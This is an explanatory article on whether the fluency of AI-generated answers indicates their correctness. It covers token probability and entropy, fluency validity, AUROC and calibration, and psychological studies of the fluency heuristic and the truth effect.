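# Fluency as a sign of correctness in AI-generated text: how to measure it, and where it fails

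## What fluency and ecological validity mean, and how they are measured

Fluency is how easily a person recalls a name or takes in a sentence, or how easily a computer program produces one. People tend to think a statement is more likely to be true when it reads smoothly. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, almost always write smoothly, so it matters how reliably their fluency indicates correctness.

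Suppose a person asks a model when the Suez Canal opened, then asks again in a fresh conversation. The two replies are equally assured and identical except that one gives 1869 and the other gives 1859. The canal opened in 1869, and 1859 is the year digging began. Whether fluency can distinguish the correct reply from the wrong one depends on which kind of fluency we mean and how we measure it.

### A cue, a criterion and a domain

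The vocabulary comes from Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception who did his main work between the 1930s and the 1950s. He started from the premise that people can seldom inspect what they want to know (the criterion) and have to infer it from something they can see (a cue). *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of weather forecasting, where today's temperature is a cue and tomorrow's is the criterion. For a model's answer, the criterion is correctness, and the cue examined here is some measure of fluency.

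Brunswik called the strength of the link between a cue and the criterion the cue's ecological validity. Cue utilisation is the link between the cue and a person's judgment. The two can differ, because a reader may trust smooth prose that carries no information about truth, or overlook a signal that carries a good deal. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 1955 study by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond in which ten clinicians each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. The estimates correlated with the test scores at a median of 0.47. Hammond could work out how well each feature tracked measured IQ and, separately, how heavily each clinician relied on it. Fluency needs the same two measurements, because evidence that readers trust fluent text does not show whether that text is more likely to be correct.

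A cue is valid only relative to some set of cases. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* makes this point in Brunswik's terms, stating that the statistical relations between cues and hidden properties exist within a given setting, or ecology. So the claim that fluent answers tend to be correct is incomplete unless it specifies the model and the questions. The set of questions is called the domain, or reference class. Fluency may predict correctness for questions about capital cities but be useless for questions about drug doses.

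For a cue to indicate a criterion, something has to connect the two. Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008) illustrate this in *Fluency Heuristic* with the tennis player Roger Federer. A newspaper reader has no direct access to Federer's ability, but newspapers act as a mediator because they mention strong players often, and frequent mention makes a name quicker to recognise. If newspapers mentioned players mainly for their scandals, recognition speed would still vary between names but would indicate little about tennis ability. For a language model, the obvious candidate for a mediator is its training text.

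Hertwig and colleagues use "ecological validity" differently from Brunswik. They measured three links: fluency validity connects recognition speed with the criterion, surrogate validity connects the mediator with recognition speed, and ecological validity connects the mediator with the criterion. Their ecological validity therefore doesn't depend on what participants know, and would be the same for a list of cities that none of them had heard of. Brunswik would have called their fluency validity the ecological validity of recognition speed, and it is the measure of how well fluency indicates the criterion.

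Elsewhere in psychology, "ecological validity" usually means that an experiment resembles everyday life. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, trace that usage partly to a confusion with another of Brunswik's ideas, representative sampling of test situations. The general sense is the relevant one for fluency: how well a cue predicts a criterion in the settings where people use that cue.

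### Four kinds of fluency

A language model writes in tokens, which are short strings of characters: a common word, a piece of a longer word, a digit, a comma. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that after "The Suez Canal opened in" a model puts probability 0.70 on 1869, 0.20 on 1859 and 0.10 on 1867. (The figures are invented, and real models often split a year into several tokens.)

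Model fluency is how probable the model's own words were by its own reckoning. One measure is the probability of the token that came out, here 0.70 for the right reply and 0.20 for the wrong one. Another is token entropy, which describes how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the candidate tokens, and the result is in bits. Low entropy means high model fluency. The three probabilities above give 1.16 bits. If the model had put 0.98 on one year and 0.01 on each of the others, entropy would have been 0.16 bits, and an even split would have given 1.58 bits.

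Entropy and the probability of the chosen token are not interchangeable at a single step, though people often treat them as if they were. Entropy describes the distribution before a token is chosen, so it is 1.16 bits whichever year the model picks. At that step, only the probability of the chosen token can distinguish the two Suez replies. In a longer answer, the entropies can also differ after the first differing token, because the preceding text is no longer the same.

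Evaluators usually get one score per answer by averaging scores over its tokens. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, compared four scores of this type, including negative entropy and the logarithm of the highest next-token probability. Across five models, they found that tokens made of digits, mathematical symbols or punctuation had higher average certainty than tokens made of ordinary words. The later pieces of a split word also had higher certainty than the first piece, presumably because the first piece mostly determines what follows. An answer full of formulas can therefore score as more fluent than a plainly worded one even if it is no more likely to be correct.

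Answer ease is how little work a model does to produce an answer. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and an evaluator can count those tokens. The other common measure is agreement, which is the share of replies that give the same answer when an evaluator asks the model the same question ten times. In the Suez case, the answer depends on one token, so agreement is little more than an estimate of that token's probability, and about seven replies in ten would name 1869. Agreement and token probability can differ when there are many ways to word the same fact. A model may spread its probability over twenty phrasings, so that each one is improbable even though all twenty give the same answer.

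Text fluency is how grammatical, natural and coherent a finished text is, whoever wrote it. Human raters or scoring software judge it from the words alone. The two Suez sentences are equally fluent by this measure.

Felt fluency is how easy a reader finds a passage to read. Researchers measure it by asking people how easy the passage was or by timing them as they read. They can change the result without changing the words, for instance by printing the sentence in faint grey instead of black. A reader who knows the canal's history may stumble over 1859 even though the sentence is as well formed as the other version. The recognition times that Hertwig and colleagues collected are a related but rough measure, because each also includes the time to read the name and press a key.

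A model's stated confidence differs from all of these because it is text the model writes, as a number or a phrase, when a user asks how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average across its question sets but were correct 79% of the time. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) scored several signals on the same answers and found that, on every dataset it used, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence expressed in words.

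### Counting pairs

Fluency validity comes from comparing items two at a time. Take every pair in the domain whose members differ both in fluency and in the criterion. Let R be the number of pairs in which the more fluent item also has the higher criterion value, and W the number in which it has the lower one. Then

v = R / (R + W)

Random guessing would score 0.5. Near 0.5, fluency carries almost no information about the criterion, and below 0.5, the less fluent item is the better choice.

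Hertwig and colleagues used this formula but counted a pair only if the two recognition times differed by at least 100 milliseconds, reasoning that people cannot reliably notice a smaller gap.

For model answers, the criterion has only two values, correct and wrong, so only pairs with one of each count. Suppose a model gives five answers. The three correct ones have mean token probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and the two wrong ones have 0.85 and 0.60, which makes six mixed pairs. The correct answer has the higher probability in every pair except 0.70 and 0.85, so R = 5, W = 1 and v = 5/6, or 0.83. A minimum gap like that of Hertwig and colleagues, set here at 0.08, would remove the pair 0.90 and 0.85 and lower v to 4/5.

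Older work in psychology often reports the same information as Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a measure of association that runs from −1 to +1. Gamma is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by their total. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, set out the conversion:

gamma = (R − W) / (R + W) = 2v − 1

The five answers give a gamma of 4/6, or 0.67. A gamma of 0.4 and a v of 0.7 are the same result, though the gamma may look weaker.

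Machine-learning papers mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, an evaluator sets a cut-off and accepts every answer that scores above it. The evaluator then lowers the cut-off step by step, plotting the share of correct answers accepted on the vertical axis against the share of wrong answers accepted on the horizontal axis. For the five answers above, the cut-off first passes 0.95 and 0.90, so the evaluator accepts two thirds of the correct answers before any wrong one. The cut-off then passes the wrong answer at 0.85, the last correct answer and the last wrong answer, in that order. The area under the curve is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1 = 5/6.

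The match with v is no accident. Higham and Higham prove that the area equals the probability that a correct item drawn at random scores above an incorrect item drawn at random, which is what counting mixed pairs estimates. The two measures differ only in their handling of ties. Fluency validity leaves out pairs with equal scores, and AUROC gives each of them half a point. With T as the number of tied mixed pairs,

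AUROC = (R + T/2) / (R + W + T)

If the wrong answer at 0.85 had scored 0.90, one of the six pairs would be a tie, v would be 4/5, and AUROC would be 4.5/6, or 0.75.

Ties can distort the results more than that. Higham and Higham present a made-up student with 30 correct and 20 incorrect responses, each with a confidence rating. Gamma is 0.904 when the ratings are sorted into ten bins and 0.932 when the same ratings are sorted into two. Converted to the measures above, v rises from 0.95 to 0.97, while AUROC, with half credit for ties, falls from 0.94 to 0.84. In their simulations, too, counting pairs without the ties overstated the true gamma and the area method understated it, but the area method usually came closer.

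Token probabilities rarely tie because they have many decimal places. Agreement over ten repeated answers has at most ten possible values, so ties occur very often, and a high v for agreement should be reported with the number of ties.

Pooling responses across questions can also give a misleading number. Zhou and colleagues construct an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine of the responses to the first question are correct, and all ten have a certainty score of one. One response to the second is correct, and all ten have a score of zero. The pooled responses give an AUROC of 0.9 because the score separates the easy question from the hard one. Within either question the AUROC is 0.5, because every response has the same score, so the score can't help choose between two answers to the same question. Fluency validity, which drops ties, is 81/82 on the pooled set and undefined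 within each question, where every pair is tied.

The Suez puzzle is of the second type, which compares two answers to one question and appears to be harder. Zhou and colleagues averaged results over three mathematics and science benchmarks. They found that token certainty was better at ranking questions by how often a model got them right than at ranking answers to a single question, for every pairing of the five models and four scores. A published AUROC for a whole benchmark can mix the two abilities.

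*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71, which the paper describes as consistent with the average in the literature. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. This loss becomes negligible (under 5%) only when AUROC reaches about 0.95.

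### Ranking and calibration

Both v and AUROC depend only on how the answers are ranked. Calibration measures whether the probabilities match how often the answers are correct. For example, 80% of the answers to which a calibrated model gives 0.80 should be correct. Some authors confuse the two by also using "calibration" for ranking, and *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) states that it does so.

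The five answers show the difference. Their mean probability is 0.80, but three of the five are correct, so the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points if its token probabilities are read as chances of being right. It still ranks five of the six pairs correctly. Subtracting 0.20 from every score would make the average match the accuracy without changing v. A model that gave 0.60 to all five answers would also have a mean probability equal to its accuracy, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

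Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of miscalibration. An evaluator sorts answers into bins by their probability, finds the gap between mean probability and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin.

A high ECE is often easy to reduce. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.182 and an AUROC of 0.599 for mean token entropy over 790 questions. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores to probabilities, cut the ECE to 0.021. But a rising curve keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not improve weak ranking, which is what AUROC measures.

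One model can also rank its answers better than another on the same task yet be less well calibrated. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, tested five models that return a probability for each listed option and write no text. On 52 diagnostic cases, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna ranked its answers best, with an AUROC of 0.876, but it was overconfident, with a mean probability of 0.703 against an accuracy of 63.5%. Another model, Clef, ranked its answers less well but was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.066 against Luna's 0.113. The exact gaps deserve little weight because the sample is small. The lesson carries over to free text, but the figures may not, since these models only assign probabilities to listed options.

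Neither quality necessarily carries over from one domain to another. A third model in the same study, Jev, had an AUROC above 0.90 and an ECE of at most 0.03 on Spanish specialty-examination questions in rheumatology. On the diagnostic cases, which were also in rheumatology, its AUROC was 0.737 and its ECE 0.174. Of the examination answers to which Jev gave a probability of 0.90 or more, 98.5% were correct. On the diagnostic cases, it gave 13 answers a probability that high, and 11 were correct.

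## Experiments with people: when faster recognition points to the right answer

Psychologists developed fluency validity as a measure of human memory, and there too it varies by domain. The main evidence comes from four studies by Hertwig and colleagues, in which participants judged names rather than read prose. The cue was retrieval fluency, or how quickly a name comes back from memory. Hardly anyone had systematically measured the validity of this cue before 2008. Many earlier studies had looked for situations in which ease of recall misleads people, so they couldn't show how often it leads to the right answer.

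### The rule and the memory model behind it

In 2005, Lael Schooler and Ralph Hertwig proposed the fluency heuristic, a rule for deciding which of two things ranks higher on some quantity, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. If a person recognises both names, the rule is to pick the one that comes to mind faster. If they recognise only one, an older rule applies, the recognition heuristic of Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer, which is to pick the recognised name. Someone who follows either rule ignores everything else they know about the cities.

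*The limited use of the fluency heuristic* (Pohl, Erdfelder and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a German student who has heard of San Francisco a few thousand times and of San Antonio only a few hundred. The student would probably recognise San Francisco faster and, by the rule, call it the larger city, but San Antonio has more inhabitants. A cue can fail on a pair like this and still be useful over a whole domain, which is why Hertwig and colleagues counted pairs.

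Schooler and Hertwig built the heuristic into ACT-R, a computer model of human thought that stores knowledge as separate memory records. Each record has an activation, which rises whenever the person meets the item and decays between meetings. In the standard form of the model,

A = ln(Σ t^−d)

The sum runs over all past encounters, t is the time since each encounter, and d is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. If the activation is below a threshold, the model can't retrieve the record and the person doesn't recognise the name. Above the threshold, the retrieval time is

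T = F e^−A

where F is a constant that sets the time scale. Combining the two formulas gives T = F / Σ t^−d, so retrieval gets faster as encounters become more frequent or more recent.

Suppose F is 100 milliseconds and a person read one name 1, 4 and 16 days ago. The sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, and retrieval takes about 57 milliseconds. A name the person read only once, 16 days ago, has a sum of 0.25 and takes 400 milliseconds. The calculation doesn't include city size, so retrieval time can be linked to size only through the mediator, and a burst of recent news about a small town will weaken that link.

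Schooler, Hertwig and Herzog (2012), in *How Smart Forgetting Helps Heuristic Inference*, explain why a memory that decays in this way could be useful. John Anderson and Schooler had earlier found that the longer a word had been absent from *New York Times* headlines, the less likely it was to appear on a given day. Memory performance falls similarly with time. Schooler and colleagues compare memory to a word processor's list of recently opened files, which saves searching because people tend to reopen the files they used last.

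Their simulations also showed that forgetting helps people tell recognition speeds apart. The formula for T shows how this can happen. With F at 100 milliseconds, two names with sums of 4 and 2 take 25 and 50 milliseconds to retrieve, and the gap is too short for anyone to notice. If decay reduces both sums to a tenth, the times become 250 and 500 milliseconds, and the gap is ten times as long. With much more decay, both names would drop below the threshold and the person would recognise neither.

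### Five domains where the rule should work

The simulations of Schooler and Hertwig gave a mean fluency validity of 0.61. To find out whether real memories would do as well, Hertwig and colleagues showed names to 160 students at the University of Basel and timed how long they took to report whether they had heard of each one. There were five domains:

- the 118 US cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, ranked by population
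- the 100 German companies with the highest revenue
- the 106 music artists with the highest US sales
- the 50 richest athletes
- the 100 richest people in the world

For the mediator, they counted how often each name appeared in a large archive of German print media between 2000 and 2004.

With their minimum gap of 100 milliseconds, they found a fluency validity above 0.5 in every domain, ranging from 0.58 for companies and music artists to 0.66 for cities.

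The researchers repeated the measurement with new participants in their second and third studies, which left out athletes and billionaires because the Basel students had recognised only 26% and 11% of those names. The results were close to the first set:

| | US cities | German companies | Music artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names recognised, Study 1 | 53% | 47% | 68% |
| Fluency validity, Study 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
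| Fluency validity, Study 2 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Fluency validity, Study 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Recognition validity, Study 3 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Recognition validity is the corresponding figure for the recognition heuristic, the share of pairs with one recognised name in which that name ranks higher.

Fluency validity was highest for cities, where newspaper mentions also tracked the criterion best. Mentions were a poorer guide to company revenue and record sales, and validity for those domains fell toward chance. This is expected if frequency of mention connects recognition speed with size, but the pattern covers only five domains, and in two of them the students recognised few names.

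The lists may have contributed. The city list covered every US city above a fixed size, but the other four contained only people or firms at the top of their field. A company list that also included small firms might have produced a higher figure, because newspaper coverage probably distinguishes Siemens from a local builder more reliably than it distinguishes Siemens from BMW.

Hertwig and colleagues chose all five domains because they expected fluency to work there. The results show that its validity can be weak even in such a domain, but they didn't test a domain where fluency should fail completely or favor the wrong answer. They named consumer products as a candidate, because companies pay large sums to make their product names familiar, and the more familiar product need not be the better one.

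Later work suggests that such domains exist. Pohl and colleagues cite a review of 25 data sets by Stefan Herzog and Hertwig, in which mean fluency validity was 0.62. In 18 data sets that Pohl and colleagues examined themselves, it averaged 0.57 and ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. Many of these sets contained only 25 names, though, so a figure slightly below 0.5 could result from which names the researchers happened to pick.

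### Why large gaps are more reliable

In all five domains, fluency validity tended to rise with the difference between the two recognition times, as the memory model predicts. A large difference in retrieval time usually means that the person has met one name much more often than the other, which usually means that the two cities differ greatly in size. When the times are close, the cities are often similar in size, and a few extra news stories can make the smaller one faster to recognize.

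In an invented example of the effect, eight cities listed from most to least mentioned in the newspapers rank 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6 and 8 by population. A reader recognises the first four, and recognises the more-mentioned ones faster. These four cities form six pairs. The city recognised faster is the larger one in two of the three pairs that are adjacent on the list, and in all three pairs that are further apart.

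The same list shows why recognition was a better cue than speed. The fluency heuristic is right in five of the six pairs of recognised cities, or 83%. In the 16 pairs with only one recognised city, that city is larger in 15, or 94%. Newspaper coverage is no more accurate for one kind of pair than for the other. But the fluency heuristic compares only names above the recognition threshold, which are all fairly well known and therefore more alike, whereas the recognition heuristic compares a name above the threshold with one below it.

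Statisticians call this restricted range. A correlation computed only among high scorers is usually weaker than the correlation in the whole group. Hertwig and colleagues give this as the likely reason why recognition validity exceeded fluency validity in every domain they studied. For music artists in the third study, the difference almost vanished, with a recognition validity of 0.57 and a fluency validity of 0.56. A wider range can't raise recognition validity much if newspaper mentions correlate only weakly with record sales.

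The need to recognise both names also limits how often people can use fluency. They could use it on 20% to 33% of pairs, depending on the domain and study. Recognition rates roughly account for this. If a person recognises 53% of US cities, they recognise both names in about 28% of random pairs (0.53 × 0.53). Perhaps a fifth of those pairs have recognition times too close to tell apart, which leaves about 22%. Hertwig and colleagues measured 20% in their second study and 23% in their third.

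Using German or Swiss cities would have greatly raised the share, because the participants would have recognised nearly all of them. But they would also have known many of the populations and not needed a cue. Fluency is useful to people who have heard of both things but don't know the answer.

### Can people notice the difference?

People can use a valid cue only if they can perceive it. In their second study, Hertwig and colleagues showed pairs of names to 120 students in Basel and Berlin. One group saw the two names one after the other, pressed a key for each to indicate whether they recognised it, and then judged which they had recognised faster.

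Their median accuracy was 0.76 when the actual gap was longer than 100 milliseconds, and at least 0.86 when it was longer than 700 milliseconds. Below 100 milliseconds it was 0.53, with a confidence interval that included chance. These results support the 100-millisecond cut-off, which the researchers had taken from earlier work on time perception.

Fluency validity was 0.65 for cities, 0.58 for companies and 0.52 for music artists when recalculated from participants' own judgments of recognition speed instead of measured times. For artists, the confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 0.55, so a person relying on their own sense of speed may have done no better than chance.

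People were best at noticing the gaps in recognition time that were most informative. The researchers divided each participant's pairs into those with smaller and larger gaps. For cities, accuracy in judging which name was faster rose from 0.72 in the smaller-gap half to 0.84 in the larger-gap half, and fluency validity rose from 0.55 to 0.71. The small gaps that people overlook therefore mostly carry little information. For companies and artists, validity rose by only 0.04, and the confidence intervals for those increases included zero.

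### Do people follow it?

In the third study, eighty students at the Free University in Berlin saw 156 pairs of names and picked the larger city, the company with more revenue or the artist with more sales. When they recognised both names and the difference in recognition time was large enough, they picked the name they had recognised faster in 74% of city pairs, 63% of company pairs and 68% of artist pairs. Choices that went against fluency took longer, as one would expect if fluency is available at once and other knowledge takes time to recall.

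Participants followed fluency more often for artists than for companies, although in this study it was a slightly less valid cue for artists (0.56 against 0.60). They received no feedback, so they had little opportunity to learn in which domain fluency was the better guide.

Participants sometimes went against fluency and chose the name they recognized more slowly. When they did, they were right 59% of the time for cities, 47% for companies and 52% for artists. Because each choice had only two options, following fluency on those same city pairs would have been right only 41% of the time. Participants' overall accuracy on city pairs was 71%, which implies that fluency was right about 75% of the time on the pairs where they followed it. They evidently knew something about US cities that helped them decide when to ignore the faster name. For companies, overriding fluency did not help. Hertwig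 and colleagues advise caution with these figures because participants' own choices determined which pairs went into each group.

This leaves the cause unclear. People usually know more about places they have heard of often, so a student who picks the name they recognize faster may be relying on that knowledge rather than speed. The fourth study addressed this by changing fluency directly. Fifty students first saw 134 city names and judged whether each had an odd or even number of syllables. A minute later, they chose the larger city from pairs in which only one name had appeared in the syllable task.

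Participants chose the name from the syllable task 55% of the time, with a confidence interval from 52% to 59%. Half of them had seen one city of each pair in that task and half had seen the other, so the extra exposure was unrelated to population, yet it still altered their choices. The effect is small, but one glance at a name adds very little to a lifetime of encounters with it.

Existing fluency still affected participants' choices. They chose the name from the syllable task 60% of the time when it was also the one that people in an earlier study had recognised faster, and 49% of the time when it was the slower one. Without the extra exposure, the researchers expected participants to choose the slower name 45% of the time. Participants who better remembered which names had been in the syllable task seemed less affected, perhaps because they knew why those names felt familiar, but the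 evidence for this difference is weak (one-sided p = 0.06).

### How often people use fluency alone

Benjamin Hilbig pointed out in 2010 that a rule can match people's choices even if nobody uses it. Suppose an unused rule is right on 60% of pairs, and people are right on 70% for unrelated reasons. Both will be right on 42% of pairs and both wrong on 12%, so they will agree on 54%. Agreement above 50% is therefore no evidence that people use the rule.

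Hertwig and colleagues had already made a correction of this kind. For each participant in the third study, they calculated how often choices would match fluency by coincidence, given that person's accuracy and the validity of the cue. The average was 59% for cities, 53% for companies and 52% for artists. Actual agreement was 16, 11 and 15 percentage points higher, so fluency, or something correlated with it, helped predict what people chose.

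Pohl and colleagues asked a stricter question, which was how often people choose on fluency alone and ignore everything else. They estimated this with a statistical model that treats each choice as the result of one of several hidden processes. A simplified version shows the idea. Let s be the share of choices that rest on fluency alone, and m the share of the remaining choices that match fluency by coincidence. Then

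agreement = s + (1 − s)m

Suppose fluency points to the right answer on 57% of pairs, other knowledge does so on 65%, and the two are independent. They then point to the same answer on 52% of pairs (m = 0.52). Even if people rely on fluency alone in only one case out of five (s = 0.20) and on other knowledge in the rest, their choices will match fluency 62% of the time.

Pohl and colleagues reanalysed 21 data sets and estimated that people used recognition speed to choose in roughly one case in five. They also checked whether the design of the experiments had distorted the estimate. Many researchers had timed recognition after the choice task, when participants had already seen every name. This shortened recognition times by 219 milliseconds on average and reduced the share of recognised pairs with a noticeable gap between the two times from 80% to 76%. But estimated use was similar, at 0.19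 when the recognition task came first and 0.22 when it came last. Showing the same names repeatedly, up to 24 times in some experiments, also made little difference.

The two groups' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Putting Hertwig and colleagues' corrected figures into the simple formula gives an s of about 0.39 for cities, 0.23 for companies and 0.31 for artists. These values are higher than Pohl and colleagues' estimate, but much closer to it than to the raw agreement rates of 63% to 74%. The calculation is rough because it assumes that other knowledge is equally reliable whether fluency points to the right or the wrong answer.

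One reply to this criticism is that we should expect sensible people to use fluency rarely. Julian Marewski and Schooler argued in 2011 that each strategy has a "cognitive niche", a limited set of situations that suit it. Fluency suits pairs in which a person has heard of both things and knows nothing else about them. Pohl and colleagues accept this explanation and estimate how often such pairs occur. In 16 published data sets, participants had no further knowledge of either item in 21% of recognised pairs. If 80% of those pairs have a noticeable gap in recognition speed, people should rely on fluency alone in about 17% of cases.

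People who know something else about the items have good reason to use it. For pairs of recognised items with a noticeable gap in recognition speed, other knowledge was right 65% of the time on average, and it was more valid than fluency in 16 of the 21 data sets. In one experiment, participants judged which of two celebrities was older. Fame is little help in answering that question, and the estimated use of fluency was zero, but this estimate is doubtful because the statistical model fitted the data set badly.

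This criticism does not affect fluency validity. The 0.66 for US cities comes from recognition times and population figures, so it would be the same even if no participant had relied on speed. Pohl and colleagues reject the claim that people often choose by fluency alone, but they do not deny that fluency can influence people in combination with other knowledge.

### Reversing the link by training

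People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which is called the truth effect. Unkelbach (2007) proposed that this happens because people learn from experience that fluent statements are more often true. If so, it should be possible to teach them the opposite, that fluent statements are more often false. *Reversing the Truth Effect* tested this by asking people to judge whether statements were true.

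In the training described in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015), participants judged easy statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and learned after each answer whether they had been right. All the true statements were in faint colours and the false ones in strong colours that were easy to read. In the terms used for model answers, this was a completely reversed domain, with a fluency validity of zero.

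The participants then judged difficult statements without feedback and now tended to call the faint ones true. In a further experiment, the effect transferred from colour to repetition. Participants who had learned that easily legible statements were false judged new statements to be truer than ones they had seen before.

Silva and colleagues ran the training again and found that the effect of repetition was harder to reverse than that of colour. One group of 20 students learned that strongly coloured statements were false. In the test, they called 51% of faint statements true and 46% of strongly coloured ones, a modest reversal. Another 25 students learned that repeated statements were false, but they still called 62% of repeated statements true, compared with 54% of new ones.

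In a second experiment, Silva and colleagues trained people on colour and then varied colour and repetition together. The reversal for colour reappeared, but it did not spread to repetition. Participants with the reversed training called about 74% of repeated statements true and 57% of new ones. The spread that Unkelbach observed may therefore occur only when the test varies repetition alone, because people then have no reason to separate the two sources of ease. Silva and colleagues suggest that people learn over a lifetime to connect repetition with truth, and that one short training session is too little to undo this. Their samples were small, but the results of the two experiments were consistent.

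In the tests, half the statements at each level of colour contrast were true, so contrast no longer indicated whether a statement was true. Participants still applied what they had learned in training. People can correctly learn what a cue means in one domain and then apply it in another where it is uninformative.

Context can change how people interpret fluency, even without training. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, asked 49 people whether statements had circulated as fake news on social media. Participants answered yes for 52% of the statements they had seen earlier in the experiment and 42% of new ones. In another experiment, the researchers asked only whether statements were false, without mentioning social media, and repetition made people less likely to answer yes.

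Corneille and colleagues attribute the difference to people's beliefs about each setting. Someone who thinks fake news spreads widely online has a reason to be suspicious of a familiar claim there. The researchers add that this concerns how people interpret the cue, not whether the cue is valid. Half of the statements in the fake-news experiment were true, and repetition did not raise suspicion significantly more for false statements than for true ones.

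## Theory: the conditions under which fluency can track truth

In most laboratory tests of the truth effect, half the statements are false, so people gain nothing by trusting the familiar ones. Outside the laboratory, the habit may serve them better. Unkelbach's training experiments suggested that people learn from experience to link fluency with truth. In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) argue that what people learn is correct. They use the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard that a belief is justified if the mental process behind it produces true beliefs often enough, and they set "often enough" at more than half the time.

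### The argument from Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a statement is true, given that it feels fluent:

p(true | fluent) = p(fluent | true) p(true) / [p(fluent | true) p(true) + p(fluent | false) p(false)]

Here p(true) is the share of true statements among those a person has already encountered. Reber and Unkelbach assume that repetition makes a statement easier to process whether or not it is true. Then p(fluent | true) equals p(fluent | false), the two cancel, and the formula reduces to

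p(true | fluent) = p(true)

If most of the statements a person encounters are true, most of the fluent ones are true too. Nobody had directly measured the share of statements that are true, but Reber and Unkelbach think it is high because speakers usually say what they believe. They also cite a study that found errors in less than 2% of the cancer information on either Wikipedia or a professional database.

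Their main example supposes that 90% of fluent statements are true and that a person calls 60% of fluent statements true, regardless of which ones they are. (The 60% comes from an experiment in which 71 students called repeated statements true 59% of the time.) The person is right about a true statement called true and about a false statement called false:

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

Since 0.58 is above 0.5, Reber and Unkelbach count the use of fluency as justified.

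A reviewer of their paper objected with a different calculation, which covers all possible statements and not only those a person has met. Suppose one statement in a thousand is true, and that a third of the true statements are fluent but only one in a thousand of the false ones. Then

p(true | fluent) = (1/3 × 1/1000) / (1/3 × 1/1000 + 1/1000 × 999/1000) ≈ 1/4

and three out of four fluent statements are false. Reber and Unkelbach reply that people only need to judge the statements they come across. They accept that their conclusion depends heavily on which statements go into the base rate.

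### Beating the base rate

The comparison with 0.5 is misleading in both examples. The 90% example assumes equal fluency, so a statement has a 90% chance of being true whether or not it is chosen for its fluency. In the reviewer's example, fluency raises the probability of truth 250-fold, from 0.001 to 0.25, so it is a very good sign of truth even though most fluent statements are false.

The right comparison is with the base rate. It is easiest to see when Bayes' theorem is written with odds, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

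odds of right, given fluent = odds of right × p(fluent | right) / p(fluent | wrong)

Everything that fluency contributes is in the last ratio. It is 1 in Reber and Unkelbach's argument and about 333 in the reviewer's example.

Suppose a model answers questions in three subjects and gets 80% right in each, and an evaluator sorts the answers into fluent and not fluent. The figures are invented:

| | Subject A | Subject B | Subject C |
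|---|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers that are fluent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Share of wrong answers that are fluent | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fluent answers that are right | 89% | 80% | 71% |
| Other answers that are right | 57% | 80% | 91% |
| Fluency validity | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Fluent answers are right more than half the time in every subject, but they are more likely to be right than non-fluent answers only in subject A. In subject C, non-fluent answers are more likely to be right.

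Fluency validity avoids the problem because it compares right answers with wrong ones, so the base rate doesn't affect it. In subject A, only the right answer is fluent in 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 of mixed pairs, and only the wrong answer is fluent in 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08. The validity is 0.48/0.56, or 0.86, and it would be the same if the model got only 8% of its answers right. The reviewer's example has a fluency validity above 0.99.

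Reber and Unkelbach mention that it may be too pessimistic to assume that true and false statements are equally fluent. A false statement may fit less well with what a person already knows and so be harder to process, which would make fluency a better cue than their formula implies. They had no direct evidence for this, but the case for fluency needs some reason of this kind why right answers should be more fluent than wrong ones.

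### From truth to training text to model

If a language model's fluency tracks truth, the most plausible reason is that the right answer is frequent in the training text. The right answer has to appear there more often than its rivals, and the model has to assign higher probability to frequent answers than to rare ones. Hertwig and colleagues measured a similar two-link chain, from city size through newspaper mentions to recognition speed.

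Two fairly good links can make a poor chain. Suppose that the right answer is more frequent than a wrong one in 70% of pairs, and that the model finds the more frequent answer more fluent in 65% of pairs. If the two links succeed or fail independently, the more fluent answer is right when both succeed or both fail:

0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.56

If either link is at 0.5, the chain is at 0.5, however strong the other link is. If the right answer is the more frequent one in only 30% of pairs and the second link is at 0.65, the chain is at 0.44, so the more fluent answer is wrong more often than right. A model that followed its training text more closely would then be a worse guide, because raising the second link from 0.65 to 0.95 lowers the chain to 0.32.

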